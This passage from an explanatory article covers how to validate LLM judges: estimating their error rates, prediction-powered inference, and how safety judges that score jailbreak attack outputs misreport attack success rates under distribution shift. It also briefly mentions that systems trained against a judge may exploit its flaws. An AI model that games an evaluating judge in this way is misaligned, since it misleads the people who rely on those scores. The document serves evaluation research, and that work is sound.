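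Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found mismatches of this kind in real data. Gemma 4 31B judged two smaller models' answers to exam questions. On mathematics, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, but on biology it was 0.18 and 0.53. Reusing one model's error rates for the other could then lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before sharing a correction, even though this reduces the savings from sharing.

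The error rates are estimates too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On pairs with trusted labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 is a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. This uncertainty hardly matters if half of the pairs are similar. But if GPT-5.4 had labelled only 3% of them similar, those could all have been false positives, and the formula would have returned a number slightly below zero.

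Missed failures are harder to correct for. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in automated agents that handled customers' transactions. If a judge misses four out of five failures and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 2% implies a true rate of 10%. But a reported rate of zero might mean that there were no failures or that the judge can't detect the ones that occurred. To find out which, people have to read conversations that the judge passed.

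Some newer methods relax the assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets a judge's error rates differ between kinds of output. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) needs no human labels because it combines several imperfect measures, but their errors must be unrelated after accounting for features such as an item's difficulty. This assumption is risky for a panel of LLM judges, which often share errors.

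### How many human labels a judge can save

Researchers can have people label some replies from every system they evaluate, rather than rely on judge error rates measured elsewhere. *Prediction-powered inference* uses these labels to estimate and correct for the judge's bias. If a judge accepts 65% of a system's 10,000 replies, and on a random 400 of them it accepts 15 percentage points more than people do, the estimated human acceptance rate is 50%.

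Dorner and colleagues worked out how much this can save. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the best estimate without systematic error is only as precise as one from a human sample

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as large, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, on a system with 50% good replies, ρ² is about 0.495. It can therefore replace 1,000 human labels with 505 at best, although 85% of its verdicts are correct.

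Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can never save more than half of the labels. For example, if a system is right 90% of the time and a judge assesses its answers correctly 85% of the time, calling every answer right would be more accurate than using the judge. Even if the judge caught every wrong answer and erred only by rejecting right ones, ρ² would be one third, and the number of labels needed would fall from 1,000 to 667. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

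This is a serious limit for anyone evaluating the newest systems, which may be better than any available judge. It does not apply if the judge is more accurate than the system, perhaps because the judge has a reference answer or because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Evaluators can also avoid far more than half of the human judging by checking the judge on a few hundred replies and then trusting its raw verdicts, but any bias the check missed stays in the result.

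### Safety judges under distribution shift

A judge's error rates on one set of outputs may not hold on another. A difference between the outputs used to check a judge and those it later assesses is called *distribution shift*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examined its effect on judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful. For these judges, a false positive is a harmless output flagged as harmful.

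The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with four openly available models and five attack methods. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged. They rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and paid annotators who had passed a short quiz labelled the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the paid annotators' decisions about whether an output was harmful.

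They then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of the outputs, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another.

Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic of the request. For the same attack, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on outputs from a larger Gemma model. Each combination had only 137 outputs on average, so a single gap of this size could be due to chance.

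Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. On Llama's outputs, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much either, and on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

These errors inflated the reported success rates of attacks. Evaluators usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the resulting outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, an attack that produces 100 harmless outputs has a 63% chance of being counted as successful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

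One correction multiplies the judge's reported rate of harmful outputs by its *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful outputs the judge missed. If a judge flags 40% of outputs and half of those are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. But if the judge also misses a fifth of all harmful outputs, the true rate is 25%.

Screening by StrongREJECT made the sample much harder to judge than ordinary outputs, because it removed most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are obvious refusals, which a judge always labels correctly, and it is right about 55% of the time on the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, yet it could look close to useless on a sample like this one. The harder sample is still relevant to attack success rates, because these depend on the outputs that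 judges flag.

This design also means the study provides little evidence about missed harm. People never saw the outputs that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so any harmful ones went uncounted. The researchers chose the design because reading thousands of refusals would have used up their labelling budget. A random sample of even a few hundred unflagged outputs would have given a rough estimate of how many were harmful.

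The study also does not establish how much of the low accuracy comes from distribution shift. That would require testing the same judges on ordinary outputs with the same labelling rules. The human raters labelled compliance regardless of whether the content would work, so a judge with a different definition of harm would disagree with them for that reason alone. The four judges are also specialised classifiers that were several generations old by 2026, so the result may not apply to the best current LLM judges.

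The paper is also inconsistent about its data. It reports 6,442 labels in one passage, but its two groups of labels add up to 6,642. It swaps the groups' percentages, describing 1,437 outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 as 22%. It also reports that higher labels on the scale from 1 to 5 were rarer, which is possible only if about 22% of the outputs were labeled harmful. In that case, people rated nearly four fifths of the outputs flagged by StrongREJECT as harmless.

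As a partial remedy, the researchers picked the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of this gain may be luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A test limited to easily judged requests would also leave out subtler kinds of harm.

### Whether the score measures a good conversation

A judge can match human verdicts closely and still fail to measure what a developer cares about. A score has *construct validity* if it reflects the quality it is named after, such as helpfulness. Agreement with people is evidence of construct validity only if those people could recognise the quality. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers after reading for a few minutes. A judge that imitated them perfectly would have accepted the same wrong answers, and one that checked the facts more carefully would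 have agreed with them less.

Fooling a judge is weaker evidence still, because it shows only that a system's replies resemble human ones in the respects the judge can detect. Resembling a human is a suitable goal for a simulated user but not for a medical assistant, since people often give bad medical advice.

Developers can test construct validity more directly by changing one thing at a time in a response. A helpfulness score should fall if someone replaces a correct dose with a dangerous one, and stay about the same if someone adds a polite but empty paragraph. Sai and colleagues used such changes to expose ADEM's faults. These tests can reveal a bad measure, but passing them doesn't prove that the score captures everything that matters.

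Another way to validate a judge is to compare its scores with what happened later. For example, a company could check a week after a chat about a refund whether the money had arrived. If solved and unsolved cases had similar scores, the judge was probably responding to something else, such as tone. The cases compared must be similarly difficult, because easy requests are more likely to be solved however well the chatbot handles them. Some qualities, such as how well a chatbot comforts a grieving person, have no clear outcome to check, so developers have to say whose opinion they are using and why.

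### A minimum validation report

Anyone asked to trust an automated judge could reasonably request the following:

1. **Purpose:** the quality that the score should measure, and the smallest difference between systems that would matter.
2. **Judge:** the exact model version, prompt and settings, and how often a rerun changes the verdict.
3. **People:** who labelled the conversations, their instructions and expertise, how many labelled each item, and how well they agreed with each other.
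4. **Sample:** how the researchers chose the conversations. These should come from the systems under evaluation and include some that the judge did not flag.
5. **Errors:** the number of good and bad replies that the judge accepted and rejected, for each system and main topic. Estimating a specificity near 0.8 to within five points takes about 250 bad replies. If one reply in ten is bad, that means labelling about 2,500 random replies.
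6. **Results:** raw and corrected scores, with margins of error that include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the purpose is to rank systems, the report should also list the pairs that people and the judge put in opposite orders.
7. **Exposure:** whether developers selected or trained any of the systems using this judge. If so, the report should include an audit for exploitable flaws and new human labels collected after the training.
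8. **Outside evidence:** at least one check that doesn't rely on the same kind of human rating, such as a known fact, a deliberate change to the replies or a later outcome.
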